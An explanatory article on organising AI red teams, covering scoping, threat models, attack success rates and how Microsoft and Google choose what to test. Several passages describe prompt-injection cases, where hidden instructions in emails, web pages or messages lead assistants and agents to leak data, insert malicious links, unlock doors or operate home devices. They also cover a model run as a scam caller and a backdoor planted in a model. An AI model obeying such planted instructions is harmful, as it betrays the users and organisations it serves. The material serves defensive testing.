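# Building an AI red team: choosing its scope, measuring risk and making the case for worst-case testing

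## What an AI red team does and decides

An AI red team is a group that an organisation authorises to attack or misuse its AI systems in order to find failures. The blue team defends the system being tested and fixes what the red team finds. Both names come from American war games, in which a blue team faced a red team that played the enemy. Computer security later adopted the practice. Skilled hackers try to break into a particular building or network, with the owner's consent, to show the owner where the defences are weak.

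AI red teams are older than today's chatbots. According to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), Microsoft's team began by testing for ordinary security flaws and evasion attacks, in which someone alters an input so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. Its work expanded as models became more capable, began to handle images and sound, and gained access to outside tools. For many people, "AI red teaming" now means trying to make a large language model, like those behind ChatGPT, produce something its developer has forbidden.

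Practitioners disagree about whether red teaming requires imitating an attacker. In December 2024, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University held a workshop on AI testing for people from universities, government and industry. Participants generally agreed that red teaming involves adversarial methods, but some red teamers hold that it also includes safety tests in which nobody imitates an attacker (CSET, 2025). The wider definition is probably more useful for a company, because a team that only imitates attackers may miss serious failures, such as a customer asking an innocent question and receiving dangerous advice.

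### How red teaming differs from other tests

Suppose a company that sells kitchen appliances online plans to release a customer chatbot next month. The chatbot answers questions about products, looks up orders and can issue small refunds. A penetration test, which is an attempt to break into a computer system through its technical weak points, could check, for example, whether an outsider can get from the chatbot's web server into the customer database. A benchmark, which is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, would measure what share of 500 standard questions about returns the chatbot answers correctly, and whether last week's update raised that share. An audit, which compares records and conduct with a standard, would check whether the company deletes chat transcripts after 90 days, as its privacy policy promises.

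The red team's question is more open. How could a person, hostile or merely confused, bring this chatbot to do serious harm?

In practice, the line between red teaming and other kinds of testing is blurred, and tools labelled for red teaming differ so much that a manager learns very little from hearing that staff "ran a red teaming tool". For a follow-up on threat models and tools, CSET examined 23 resources for AI red teaming, 18 of which could run tests directly against a system. Some are effectively benchmarks. Garak, from the chip company NVIDIA, runs many ready-made attacks quickly, but a fixed list of inputs may miss failures that emerge only over several turns of conversation. Others, such as Inspect from the UK AI Security Institute, let a team build its own tests, but the team must supply the data and code. More than half of the tools used an AI model to judge whether an answer was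 harmful, and CSET found no discussion in their documentation of how reliable those judgements are.

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), a survey of the field with case studies, examines how each exercise defined success, which model the team tested and at what stage of its life cycle, how much of its inner workings the testers could see, and which risks they were looking for.

### The stages of an exercise

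The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) divides a red-teaming exercise into 15 steps, from the first proposal to the checks after problems are fixed, and assigns people to them.

An exercise begins with its aim. The appliance company's might be to learn, before release, whether the chatbot could expose customers' data or give advice that gets somebody hurt. The managers responsible for the AI system, or the security department, write a proposal covering the purpose, threats, people and cost, and senior management decides whether to go ahead. The central figure is the attack planner, who designs and runs the attacks and must be independent of the system's managers. Data scientists and experts in the business join the team. A company without the right skills can hire outsiders, preferably under a contract that covers confidentiality and forbids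 subcontracting.

The red team and the system's managers then agree on the scope, a written list of the systems, harms, actors and methods that the exercise covers and those it leaves out. To choose well, they need to understand the risk surface, which is every point in a system and its use where harm could arise, by attack or by accident. For the appliance company, this includes the box where customers type, the product reviews that the chatbot reads, the refund function, the language model rented from a supplier, and the customer who follows the chatbot's advice in the kitchen. The institute wants the whole system in scope because a well-tested model from a supplier does not make the software around it safe.

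Scope depends on a threat model, which states who might cause harm, with what abilities, by what route and to what effect. CSET's follow-up gives two examples from real exercises. In the first, a company assistant can read and send email. Attackers who know something about the assistant hide instructions in text it will read, a technique called prompt injection, and it sends them private company data. In the second, a public chatbot with some knowledge of law gives false legal information to users who mean no harm, and they are fined after relying on it in court. Tests designed for the email assistant would reveal almost nothing about the legal chatbot's risks.

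CSET compares choosing a threat model to hiring a team to break into a bank vault. The bank would give the team lockpicks and rope if it feared cat burglars, but personnel files if it feared someone talking their way in. Lockpicks could spoil a test of the second threat, since employees would find them suspicious. Organisations write threat models in different orders, and Microsoft's red team starts from the possible harm and works back to its causes.

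The team decides whether attackers will see the system's design (a white-box test) or work without knowledge of its internals (a black-box test). If the system uses a commercial model, black-box testing is usually the only option for that component. The team also chooses between testing the live service, which gives the most realistic results but may disrupt customers, and testing a separate copy, which may behave differently. It agrees on rules of engagement, such as whose systems it may touch, as well as the conditions for stopping and a plan in case a real attack occurs during the exercise.

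Writing scenarios involves the most people. The attack planner describes the weak spots. Data scientists and security staff judge whether an attack on each one is feasible and how far the damage would spread through the company's systems. The system's managers, the business experts and the risk department then translate that damage into lost sales, lawsuits and harm to reputation. The team uses this discussion to pick the scenarios most likely to succeed and those with the greatest impact. High-risk scenarios go into the report even if the team decides not to run the attack for legal, ethical or social reasons. This is sensible because the most alarming scenarios often can't be acted out safely.

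The attack planner leads the testing. Automated tools first try a broad range of known attacks. They produce many false alarms, so experts check the apparent successes by hand, adapt the methods that work to the company's own system, and see whether a bad answer from the model leads to real damage. They keep detailed records because the company will need them later to repeat the attack. When the tests end, the managers close the temporary accounts and restore any defences they had relaxed.

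The attack planner then writes a first report on what succeeded, under what conditions, and whether the system's operators noticed. The system's managers write the final report, which adds the likelihood and the business impact, and present it to senior management if necessary. This lets managers whose release date is at stake make the final judgment on how serious a finding is, a weakness that the risk department's involvement only partly offsets. A company might do better to send both reports to senior management.

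The same managers plan the repairs with the security, information systems and risk departments, starting with emergency measures and then more fundamental ones. Senior management approves the plan. In the Japan AI Safety Institute's process, the red team then disbands. Afterwards, someone checks the new settings or, if necessary, repeats the attacks to confirm that the repair works. The institute also recommends further exercises after release, for example when the company changes the model or its standing instructions. A company that expects to run these exercises regularly has a good reason to keep a permanent team, because a new group would have to learn the system each time.

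The guide is becoming dated. The Japan AI Safety Institute published version 1.10 in March 2025, and in August 2026 that was still the latest version on its Japanese page for the guide, *AIセーフティに関するレッドチーミング手法ガイド* (2024). On 7 July 2026 the institute extended its companion guide on what to evaluate, *AIセーフティに関する評価観点ガイド* (2026), to cover AI agents, which are systems that plan and act with some independence. The update added two subjects for evaluation: an agent's autonomous behaviour and its interaction with the outside world. Teams that test agents should add both to the stages in the older guide. South Korea's science ministry and internet security agency also published a red teaming guide on 7 July, with targets in four layers, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Korea Ministry of Science and ICT and Korea Internet and Security Agency* (2026).

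### What a finding proves

Suppose the appliance company's red team gets the chatbot to reveal another customer's address. This proves that the failure can happen, but the company still doesn't know how often it will happen or whether the team has found every way to cause it.

Frequency is hard to establish partly because language models are probabilistic, so the same input can produce different outputs. An attack that fails during the exercise may succeed after release. The Japan AI Safety Institute therefore advises teams to define success in advance and to fix the number of times they will repeat each attack. If an attack works 1% of the time, a team that tries it 50 times has about a 60% chance of never seeing it work (0.99^50 ≈ 0.6). If the public then tries it 10,000 times, it will work about 100 times.

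Many teams report an attack success rate, the share of test attempts that produce the failure they were looking for. This rate describes only the team's own attempts. A rate of 2% does not mean that 2% of customer conversations will go wrong, because most customers are not attacking the system, and a determined attacker may succeed more often than the testers did.

A clean result also calls for caution. When every attack fails, the company has some evidence that its defences hold against those attacks, on that version of the system, from people with that much skill and time. The defences may still fail against an attacker who has six months to work on them.

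### Weaknesses of current practice

Participants in the CSET workshop had a basic complaint about measurement in their own field. Companies promise to "red-team a model for safety", and listeners take this as an assurance that the model will be safe, but red teaming alone fixes nothing. Its results also depend on the organiser's guesses about which harms matter, since those guesses determine who joins the team and what they look for. CSET suggests testing the model with and without its safeguards to see what they contribute, and measuring how much a tester must change a prompt to get past the defences of different versions. Both methods would make comparisons fairer, but the appliance company couldn't use them to estimate how many customers to expect trouble from.

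Another concern was the narrow scope of most exercises, which test a model on its own although much of the danger comes from what surrounds it, such as the search engine it consults or the network that an attacker wants to enter. The suggested remedies are to test whole systems, release a product to a small group of users first, and include members of the public in some exercises. CSET also raises the possibility of listing what a model may do instead of continually extending the list of what it may not do. That seems to suit a shop's chatbot, which has only a few proper tasks, but not a general assistant.

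Companies also publish little about how they test, partly to protect trade secrets and avoid helping attackers. Workshop participants wanted more openness, and CSET proposed that a standards body such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology collect and publish good practice. CSET researchers Ji and Shea-Blymyer later interviewed 17 practitioners and found that reporting was still inconsistent. They presented their findings at the hacker conference DEF CON 34 in *Improving AI Red-Teaming by Systematizing Red-Teaming Reports*. The practitioners did agree that a report should contain the threat model, the details of the method, the harms that testing revealed, and information that helps someone fix them.

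The last difficulty is giving developers a reason to test more thoroughly. Legal liability for harm might do this, but the harm an AI system's output causes is hard to quantify, and liability would not require anyone to publish results. CSET thought narrower rules, such as those protecting children, were more politically feasible. Until such rules exist, pressure for better testing has to come largely from inside the company.

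### Three decisions before a release

The appliance company has four weeks and two testers, so it first has to decide the scope of testing. The testers could focus on strangers who try to extract refunds, on hidden instructions in product reviews, or on ordinary customers who ask about a faulty cooker, but they can't cover all three properly.

The testers might cover some of each and find three failures. The chatbot often misstates the deadline for returns, sometimes grants a refund it should refuse and, in one of 200 attempts, told a tester posing as a customer who smelled gas to try lighting the cooker again. To decide which to fix first, the company needs some measure of how often each failure would occur among real customers and how much harm it would do.

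The company's leaders make the third decision, and the red team has to persuade them. Fixing the gas advice would delay the release by a month. The chatbot has no customers yet, so the sales director's point that no customer has been hurt is not evidence that the advice is safe.

The gas advice is a worst-case scenario, meaning a plausible event, however unlikely, whose loss the organisation, its customers or the public could not easily absorb. To call an event plausible, the team must be able to show how the system as it stands could lead to the loss. The most likely failure, by contrast, is the wrong deadline for returns. If that mistake happens 1,000 times a year and costs £20 each time, it costs £20,000 a year. An accident that costs £20 million and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening in a given year also costs £20,000 a year on average. The averages are equal, but the company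 could pay £20,000 every year and might not survive a £20 million loss.

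## Microsoft: choosing scope by starting from possible harm

The appliance company's testers got the dangerous gas advice once in 200 attempts. They would have been more likely to find it if they had first asked how a kitchen shop's chatbot could get somebody hurt, then tried the questions most likely to cause that harm. Microsoft's AI red team starts from possible harms and then chooses its tests, though it took several years to arrive at the range of harms it now considers.

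### How the remit grew

Ram Shankar Siva Kumar recalls in SC Media's *An inside look at Microsoft's AI Red Team* that he founded the team in 2018 to make AI systems fail by any means necessary. The team published the tools and the list of known failures from its early security work. Before ChatGPT's public release in 2022, it got access to GPT-4, a much more capable language model from OpenAI. It found that its tools, list and procedures no longer worked, and it had to rethink what counted as an attack, who might carry one out and what damage would follow.

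Before Microsoft released Bing Chat, its search chatbot, in February 2023, it considered both what attackers could do and how the chatbot might harm people who used it as intended. Attackers no longer needed much skill, since anyone who could type could try to manipulate a chatbot. That August, Microsoft reported that dozens of specialists had spent hundreds of hours looking for failures. They tested the whole search service as well as the model behind it. According to Microsoft, the red team's members play characters ranging from a teenager pulling a prank to an adversary trying to steal data.

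This work needs people with skills beyond security engineering. Siva Kumar's team includes experts in neuroscience, bioweapons and social psychology, and its members together speak 17 languages fluently.

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) covers more than 80 operations on over 100 products between 2021 and October 2024. According to SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products*, 45% of the products were apps and features, 24% were models, 16% were plugins (add-ons that connect a model to other software) and 15% were copilots, Microsoft's name for its AI assistants. About three quarters of the products were therefore more than a bare model, which makes Microsoft's work an exception to the pattern criticized at the CSET workshop, where the complaint was that most exercises test a model on its own.

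As the number of products grew, fully manual testing became impractical, so the team built PyRIT, a free tool that varies prompts, runs attacks and scores the answers. People still decide which risks matter, and they judge answers in fields such as medicine, where automated scoring is less reliable.

The red team ran more than 100 operations in 2025, 1.5 times its testing of the year before, according to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026). Between July 2025 and June 2026, Microsoft reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features before release. The red team almost certainly didn't examine most of them, although the periods differ and one operation can cover several products. Microsoft uses the team for new, high-impact technology, while product teams also assess their own work.

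So the company makes a decision about scope before the red team does. Staff answer a few factual questions about a planned release, and a system uses the answers to assign the safety requirements. A separate review covers uses that could affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause serious physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. That review handled more than 450 cases in the same twelve months.

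### Five parts, starting from the last

The red team describes each failure in five parts. The system is the whole model or application being tested. The actor is the person the team imitates, who may be a scammer or a benign user with no intent to attack. The methods range from the broad stages of an attack to the exact steps needed to repeat it. The weakness is the flaw that lets the methods work, and the impact is what happens as a result.

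Keeping the parts separate makes a finding easier to judge. "We achieved a prompt injection" describes a method but not any resulting harm. Microsoft (2025) counts a successful injection as a vulnerability only if it affects security, for instance by leaking data.

Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend that a red team start from the possible impact and work backwards through the ways an adversary could bring it about. They expect this to produce more findings that matter outside the laboratory. The approach helps because a red team's time is limited and a language model can misbehave in endless ways, many of them harmless. A team that starts with a catalogue of attacks learns which ones were worth running only after it has found out which ones work. If it starts from the harm, it can drop an attack before spending a week on it. It can also look for routes to the harm that no catalogue of attacks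 contains, because no attacker uses them.

The team then looks for the easiest route to the harm, because real attackers tend to do the same. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite an analysis of 100 phishing pages, fake web pages used to steal passwords, that had slipped past a machine-learning filter. The attackers had relied on simple tricks such as stretching a company's logo. Researchers have focused more on attacks that use the model's inner workings to calculate the best input, but these take a lot of computing power and usually need full access to the model.

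One weakness of this method is that nobody can work backwards from a harm they haven't thought of. Bullwinkel and colleagues admit that harms are often difficult to anticipate, and the team's experience with GPT-4 suggests that a list of them can quickly go out of date. A red team should probably keep some time for exploring without a particular harm in mind.

### An assistant that summarises email

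Bullwinkel and colleagues give the example of an assistant that summarises a user's email. Suppose the harm to avoid is the exposure of confidential information. In one route to that harm, a scammer sends the user an email containing hidden instructions. The assistant cannot reliably distinguish these from its proper instructions, so it puts a malicious link in the summary, and the user clicks the link because they trust the summary.

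Microsoft warns that if the assistant can also send email, a hidden instruction might make it send phishing links to the user's colleagues. The messages would come from a genuine account and pass the usual checks for forged senders.

An AI product can also expose confidential information without an attacker. On 21 January 2026, customers began reporting that Microsoft's Copilot Chat was using emails with confidential labels in its answers, even though their organisations had set a rule to prevent this. In an advisory of 3 February, Microsoft blamed a code error that affected the Sent Items and Drafts folders, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026).

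| Part | A scammer's email | A request for a summary |
|---|---|---|
| System | The assistant, the mailbox and the links it can display | The assistant, the mailbox and the rule protecting labelled email |
| Actor | A scammer outside the company | An employee who wants to save time |
| Methods | Hidden instructions in a message | An ordinary question |
| Weakness | The model confuses the text it reads with its instructions | A code error defeats the rule in two folders |
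| Impact | Data leaves the company, or malware gets in | Confidential text appears in a summary |

The harm from the code error seems to have been small. Microsoft said nobody had gained unauthorised access, Turner reported in *Microsoft Error Sees Confidential Emails Exposed to AI Tool Copilot*. The assistant drew on users' own folders, although TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* noted that whole threads there probably included incoming messages. The notice also appeared on a support site for health service staff in England, where a leak could have been far more serious. The NHS said the error had not exposed patient information, according to Ada Derana.

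Putting a confidential label on a draft and asking for a summary of it takes a few minutes. A team would think of that test quickly if it began with confidential text turning up in the wrong place, but would have little reason to try it if it began with prompt injection. The error doesn't prove that Microsoft's red team missed anything, since the rule may never have been in its scope.

The two routes are also connected. In 2025 Microsoft listed labels and rules of this kind among its protections against prompt injection, because an assistant can't leak a file it can't read. While the error lasted, hidden instructions in a scammer's email might have reached labelled drafts too. The red team should therefore include the defences in its scope and test them like any other software.

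Thinking about impact also affects how Microsoft fixes problems. It assumes that some injections will succeed and tries to design its products so that those injections do no damage. Some of its defences only make an injection less likely to succeed, such as the filter for hidden instructions that it switched on by default in July for customers on certain business email plans (Microsoft, 2026). Others rule out a particular result. Microsoft can block a known route by which data leaves, or require the user to approve and send whatever the assistant drafts.

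Bullwinkel and colleagues advise developers to assume that a model given untrusted text could produce any output, including any private information it has received. A tester can save time by starting from the same assumption, treating a prompt injection as already successful and checking what the assistant could access and do.

### What the team leaves out

Even a list of tests based on possible harms will be too long. Bullwinkel and colleagues shorten it by asking what the system can do and where people will use it.

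If a small model can't read text in a particular code, testing whether it follows malicious instructions written in that code would waste time. A model with only rudimentary knowledge of biological weapons may not need testing for dangerous advice about them. More capable models can need more tests. In Microsoft's Phi-3 family, the larger models generally followed instructions better, which made them more useful but may also have made it easier to get them to break their safety rules.

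Asking how a model will be used is a check on asking what it can do, because the same abilities can carry more risk in one use than in another. A model that invents a detail in a short story does little harm, but the same model could change a patient's treatment by inventing an allergy in a summary of their records. Since even a limited model can do serious damage in some uses, a lack of ability is a good reason to drop a particular route to harm but a poor reason to call the product safe.

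Both answers can go out of date. The appliance company can skip tests of outgoing email because its chatbot can't send any, but it will need them once somebody adds that feature. If the team writes down why it skipped each test, it will know which ones to add after a change.

People also use products in ways their designers didn't plan. Microsoft analyzed Copilot conversations and found that health questions dominated use on mobile phones, and that nearly one in five health conversations involved someone's own symptoms. A product manager asked what a general assistant is for might never mention this. For a product already on the market, the red team should look at records of real use before deciding what to leave out of scope.

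### A scam, a user in distress and an old video component

In one operation the team tested whether a leading language model could run a scam from start to finish. It got the model to accept the task and connected it to ordinary software for recognising and producing speech, so that it could talk to a victim. The demonstration worked, though Bullwinkel and colleagues give no figure for how many people it would have fooled. The potential victim is someone who has never used the product and may not know it exists. If the team had limited its scope to the model's written answers to its own users, it would have missed both this victim and the danger of combining the model with other tools.

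The team has also tested how chatbots respond to people in distress. Testers held long conversations while playing a user who had lost a loved one, wanted mental health advice or intended self-harm. They needed a believable character and enough turns for the conversation to develop, but they did not need to use an attack.

Failure is hard to define here because a reply that comforts one person may harm another. The team was working with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidelines that describe each situation, give examples of acceptable and risky replies, and rank the possible harm by severity. Including this kind of harm in the scope therefore means finding the experts before testing starts. Testers may also read a great deal of disturbing material, so Bullwinkel and colleagues want them to be able to step away from the work and get mental health support.

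They also argue that harmful content is probably worse when a benign user triggers it by accident than when an attacker forces the model to produce the same words. This seems right, since the attacker expects the content, while a benign user in distress may take it as advice.

An AI service that processed video had a much older kind of security flaw, which did not involve the language model. The service used an outdated version of a common video component, and an attacker could have used a specially made file to reach the company's internal resources. The service's developers updated the component and isolated it from the network. A team that tested only the AI would have judged the product safe, which is a good reason to include someone who knows ordinary software security.

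### Separating the people who find from the people who fix

Microsoft's red team only identifies risks. The product teams are responsible for fixing them and have the resources to do it. The red team is also separate from the people who build the technology, so its members have no design or release date of their own to protect. They can move on to the next product after reporting what they found. If they also had to fix every problem, they could hardly run 100 operations a year, and they would often be repairing software they knew less well than the engineers who wrote it.

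Some knowledge is lost when the tester who understands why an attack worked hands the problem to someone who has to learn about it from a report. If a deadline is close, the product team may block only the exact wording the testers used and leave the underlying weakness unfixed. Managers in the Japan AI Safety Institute's process face a similar temptation because they write the final report on their own system.

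Repairs can also create new risks, which a single round of testing won't reveal. Bullwinkel and colleagues therefore recommend repeating testing and repair until the system withstands a wide range of attacks, as Microsoft did with its Phi-3 models. They suggest that purple teaming, in which attackers and defenders work together continuously, may be even more effective. A company that copies Microsoft's division of labour should at least let the red team retest each repair and have the product team explain in writing why it decides not to fix a finding.

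The two sides also need to agree on when a repair is good enough. In security, the usual aim is to make an attack cost more than the attacker could gain from it. That works for the scammer and the email assistant, but not for the grieving user, who isn't weighing costs against gains. In that case, the company has to decide how rare a harmful reply must be before it accepts the risk.

### How much the record proves

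Most of this evidence comes from Microsoft. Bullwinkel and colleagues selected five cases from more than 80 operations, and outsiders can't tell how typical those cases are. Even with that many operations, the team could still miss a lot.

The most useful figure that Microsoft hasn't published is the share of serious failures that its red team missed. For the products the team tested, Microsoft could estimate this by dividing the number of serious failures found after release by the total found before and after. Outsiders have reported some failures. Customers reported the problem with confidential emails, and an independent researcher, Johann Rehberger, reported a way for data to leak through an assistant's output. Microsoft's security response centre handled more than 11,000 submissions in 2025, but the company doesn't say how many involved products that the red team had examined. Even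 a published rate would probably be too low, because a distressed user who gets bad advice may never realise it or report it.

Microsoft's approach also leaves a gap in measuring how often harms occur, even when the team repeats its tests. When Bullwinkel and colleagues tested an image generator for gender bias, they ran each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the pictures by hand. This gives a rough rate, but only for those prompts. Microsoft researchers have since found significant problems with the validity of common red-teaming metrics and of AI models used as judges, and warned that these problems can lead to unreliable conclusions about safety. Microsoft deserves credit for publishing these findings, but they are also a reason to be careful with any success rate that a red team reports, including Microsoft's.

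Over the year covered by its 2026 report, Microsoft worked with ten outside firms that have general expertise in AI risk and red teaming, and with eight firms and government institutes that specialise in severe risks such as biological, chemical and cyber weapons. In May 2026 it agreed to let American and British government institutes test its most advanced models before release, according to ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing*. The British agreement also covers research on how chatbots deal with users in sensitive situations. The tests focus on national security and large-scale dangers to the public, so they would be unlikely to catch an error affecting a user's Drafts folder.

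### The External Red Team Alliance

Seventeen languages still leave out most of the world's languages. Microsoft had done the safety training for its Phi-3.5 models only in English, but it carried over surprisingly well when the team tested the models in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English. Bullwinkel and colleagues did not know whether this would hold for languages with less text to learn from. Translation alone wouldn't answer that question, because what counts as harmful also varies between cultures.

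Microsoft announced its External Red Team Alliance on 27 July 2026, partly to fill gaps of this kind. Siva Kumar (2026), in *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*, argues that finding many of the most dangerous failures requires specialist, linguistic or regional knowledge that no internal team can fully supply. Through the alliance, Microsoft has given money to 18 university laboratories on six continents, with no conditions on its use, and is building a network of specialists who can join red team operations.

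The gifts may do little for Microsoft's products in the short term. New York University's Alignment Research Group received $25,000 towards its existing research on the longer-term effects of highly capable AI, according to NYU (2026). The sum is modest and comes without conditions, which protects the researchers' independence but also means they don't have to test anything for Microsoft.

The network of specialists could matter more for scope. Someone who speaks the language of a particular country and knows how fraudsters operate there might name a harm that the permanent team would never have considered. Microsoft would have to consult the specialists before it settles the scope, but the announcement mentions only their part in the testing. It also gives no terms for publishing their findings, so the alliance may improve the tests without making Microsoft's record easier to check. A smaller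 company could get some of the same benefit by asking a few customers and outside experts (perhaps a gas engineer, for the appliance company) what could go wrong before its testers write the first scenario.

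## Google: thinking like an attacker under fixed rules

Google's AI red team picks an attacker and works forward, whereas Microsoft's picks a harm and works back to its causes. Google set up the team in 2023 beside an ordinary red team that was already more than ten years old. Its members imitate government hackers, criminals, political activists and disloyal employees.

In *How Google Does It*, Fabian and Rosenblatt (2026) explain that the team begins an exercise by deciding who the attacker is, what they can do and what they want. It then works out what the attacker would target and the steps they would take to get there. Daniel Fabian, who directs red teaming at Google, relies on imagination because real attacks on AI systems have so far been too rare for a company to learn most of its weak points from experience. Ordinary security, by contrast, draws on a long record of past break-ins.

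### An agent that can open the front door

Fabian and Rosenblatt mention unlocking a front door and ordering food as two abilities that make an AI agent attractive to attackers. Suppose a company sells a household agent that can do both. It reads the family's messages, controls the lock and has a payment card.

The team might start with a burglar who has no account with the company and no great technical skill, but who knows the address and can send the family a message. He wants the door open while nobody is home. He would probably try to plant instructions in text that the agent will read while doing something the family asked for, so that it unlocks the door. The team can test whether the agent obeys a stranger's message and, if it does, whether a resident must confirm before the door opens and whether anyone gets an alert. The company can add the confirmation and the alert even if the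 agent can still be fooled.

Different attackers require different tests. A violent former partner may still be logged in on an old phone and can ask the agent to open the door. Testers who look only for hidden instructions would miss this, because the weakness is in the list of people whose orders the agent accepts. A dishonest shop wants the agent to buy overpriced coffee, and would profit from taking a few pounds from each of 100,000 homes. Testers who imitate the shop should check the spending limits and how the agent chooses between sellers.

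Outside researchers have already done something similar to a real product, Google's Gemini assistant. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025) reports that they got it to open windows, turn on lights and start a boiler by planting text for it to read. They rated the impact as minor because it took no special effort to reverse. That is fair if the attacker is a prankster, but a burglar could get in and steal things if the window were open for only ten minutes.

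### Persuading a machine

Fabian and Rosenblatt compare attacks on AI to social engineering, the security term for deceiving people into giving up access or information. Exploiting a flaw in ordinary software usually gives the same result every time, but a language model's answers vary. An attacker can therefore keep changing the wording until the model misbehaves, much as a con artist might call one bank branch after another until a clerk believes him. Fabian and Rosenblatt think an attacker's way of thinking is the most important asset, and that most ordinary red teams already have it.

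The comparison also supports Microsoft's practice of assuming that some injections will succeed. Banks require a second signature on large payments because they don't expect training to make every clerk immune to lies. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, warns that a company can't solve prompt injection once and move on. A clerk who has taken three strange calls may warn colleagues, but an AI system that starts each conversation afresh won't remember earlier attempts, so the company has to look for them itself.

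According to Fabian and Rosenblatt, the vast majority of AI security problems appear only after a company has built a model into a product and let it take actions or see sensitive information. An attacker gains little by manipulating a model that has no tools or private data. The main exception is theft of the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training.

*5 lessons from red teaming AI applications* (Daniels and Muneer, 2026) describes a test by Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, of a banking chatbot that was not yet in use. The testers were able to make unauthorised changes to accounts through weaknesses in the software around the model. Mandiant sells such tests, so it has an interest in reporting such weaknesses, but Microsoft's red team also found one, in the outdated video component.

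However, Google's claim is about security and doesn't cover every kind of harm. For example, a chatbot with no tools or access to secrets can still endanger a customer who smells gas by telling them to light the cooker.

### Choosing attacks that someone might use

Researchers publish more attacks than any red team could try. Google's team narrows them down using threat intelligence, which is information about what real attackers are doing, from Mandiant and the Google Threat Intelligence Group. It combines this with research from Google DeepMind and knowledge of where Google is adding AI to its products. An attack deserves more attention if criminals have begun to use it, or if a new product makes it more profitable. For example, prompt injection became more dangerous once agents could handle sensitive data and take important actions during a long task.

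In 2023 the team had little threat intelligence. Fabian said in Help Net Security's *Google's AI Red Team* that it filled the gaps with its own view of what attackers might target in future. He added that an ordinary red team can usually start exploiting a flaw as soon as it finds one, but an attack on machine learning often needs more research before anyone can try it on a real product.

In April 2026 Google published the results of a search for prompt injections on the public web. The search used Common Crawl, an archive of monthly snapshots that each cover two to three billion pages. Software looked for typical phrases, a Gemini model judged whether each was out of place on its page, and people checked the results. Many of the phrases came from articles about prompt injection. Most of the real attempts were pranks, advertising or instructions about how AI systems should treat the page.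 A small number were meant to steal data and others to delete files, but these were generally crude. Google saw no significant use of the advanced methods that researchers had published the year before.

Google reported that malicious attempts rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026 but gave no count, so the rise could be a handful of pages or thousands. The security company Forcepoint also found live examples, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*.

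This gives the makers of the household agent good evidence that the dishonest shop is a realistic attacker, since businesses already plant text to promote themselves. There is less evidence for the burglar, but Google's search left out private messages and most social media, where he would be likely to try. Threat intelligence also covers only what attackers have done so far. Google expects these attacks to become more common and more sophisticated, because agents are more valuable targets and automation makes attacks cheaper. A sensible team would let intelligence guide most of its testing and keep some time for attacks nobody has used yet that could do severe damage.

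### Working with the ordinary red team

An attacker's easiest route may not involve AI. The burglar might find it easier to guess the password for the lock's app than to fool the agent. AI specialists working alone could spend a month on the agent and never try the password.

Few people can both break into a network and corrupt a machine-learning model, so Google pairs people who have one skill with people who have the other. Fabian gave Help Net Security a fictional example. The ordinary red team tricks an employee to get into Google's internal systems. The AI red team then uses that access to plant a backdoor in a model, meaning hidden behaviour that the attacker can set off later. Neither team could have shown the whole attack alone. In 2023 Fabian led both teams, which must have made such exercises easier to arrange. A smaller company could get much of the benefit by putting one security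 tester and one machine-learning engineer on the same exercise.

Afterwards the team writes an attack narrative and shares it with the system's owners, the staff who detect intrusions and Google's leaders. Fabian said these narratives help attract investment in safety, and that Google applies the lessons to other products with the same weakness. He also said Google doesn't launch a feature if it can't do so safely, though he gave no example of a launch the red team had stopped.

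### The rules of engagement

Google's red team may attack only systems, services and devices that Alphabet, Google's parent company, fully owns and manages. This rule protects outsiders who never agreed to take part, and tests in 2026 that reached other companies' systems showed how much that protection matters. But the rule also excludes some systems that a real attacker could target. The household agent might depend on a lock maker's servers and a grocer's website, which Alphabet doesn't own. The team could build stand-ins for them, but a burglar would attack the real ones. A company in this position should ask its suppliers for a joint test or, if they refuse, state in the report that nobody has tested those links.

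Testers may not coerce, bribe or threaten anyone. A criminal might bribe a support worker, so a test that finds no problems gives the company no information about that risk. The company could still give a tester the access a bribed worker would have and see how much damage they could do.

The exercises must never touch real customer data, so testers attack synthetic accounts, which belong to invented users. If they find a flaw that would let them reach real data, they have to make sure that nobody uses it to do so. For the household agent, the team would invent a family with messages, shopping lists and visitors. The family should be as untidy as a real one, with old phones still logged in and a cousin who has borrowed the door code, because in a neat test account testers could miss the weaknesses that the former partner would use.

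The team also keeps a detailed log of everything it does. Others can audit the log, which protects both the live systems and the testers if someone later asks who caused a fault. The blue team can also use it to tell the exercise apart from a real attack. After the exercise, the two teams compare the log with what the blue team noticed and missed.

This comparison can show how quickly the defenders react. If the log records that the red team broke in at 9.10 and the first alert reached the blue team at 9.40, the intruders had half an hour. Fabian and Rosenblatt warn that attackers who use AI move so fast that they may have taken the data before an alert reaches the security staff. The timings would be worthless if the blue team could read the log during the exercise, because it would know what to look for. It therefore makes sense for one trusted person outside both teams to hold the log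 and tell the defenders, when they ask, only whether an activity is part of the exercise.

### Criticism before anything exists to attack

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) argues that the AI industry has kept red teaming's attacks but lost much of its original purpose. The paper traces the team colours back beyond American war games to one that the Prussian army adopted in 1812. It says red teaming later became a way for armies and intelligence services to question their own assumptions. The US Army, for example, set up a school that taught officers to challenge plans and consider other points of view.

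They want AI companies to do the same. They think red teaming should be a shared effort to work out what the organisation has done, or failed to do, that could make a project fail in real conditions. They dismiss the hunt for clever "gotcha" findings. Lawyers, managers, ethicists and subject experts should join the engineers, and nobody should be blamed for mistakes that are found. The work should begin when someone first proposes the system and continue through seven stages until the company retires it. At the first stage, the group asks whether the problem needs AI at all, whom the system might harm and what it must never do.

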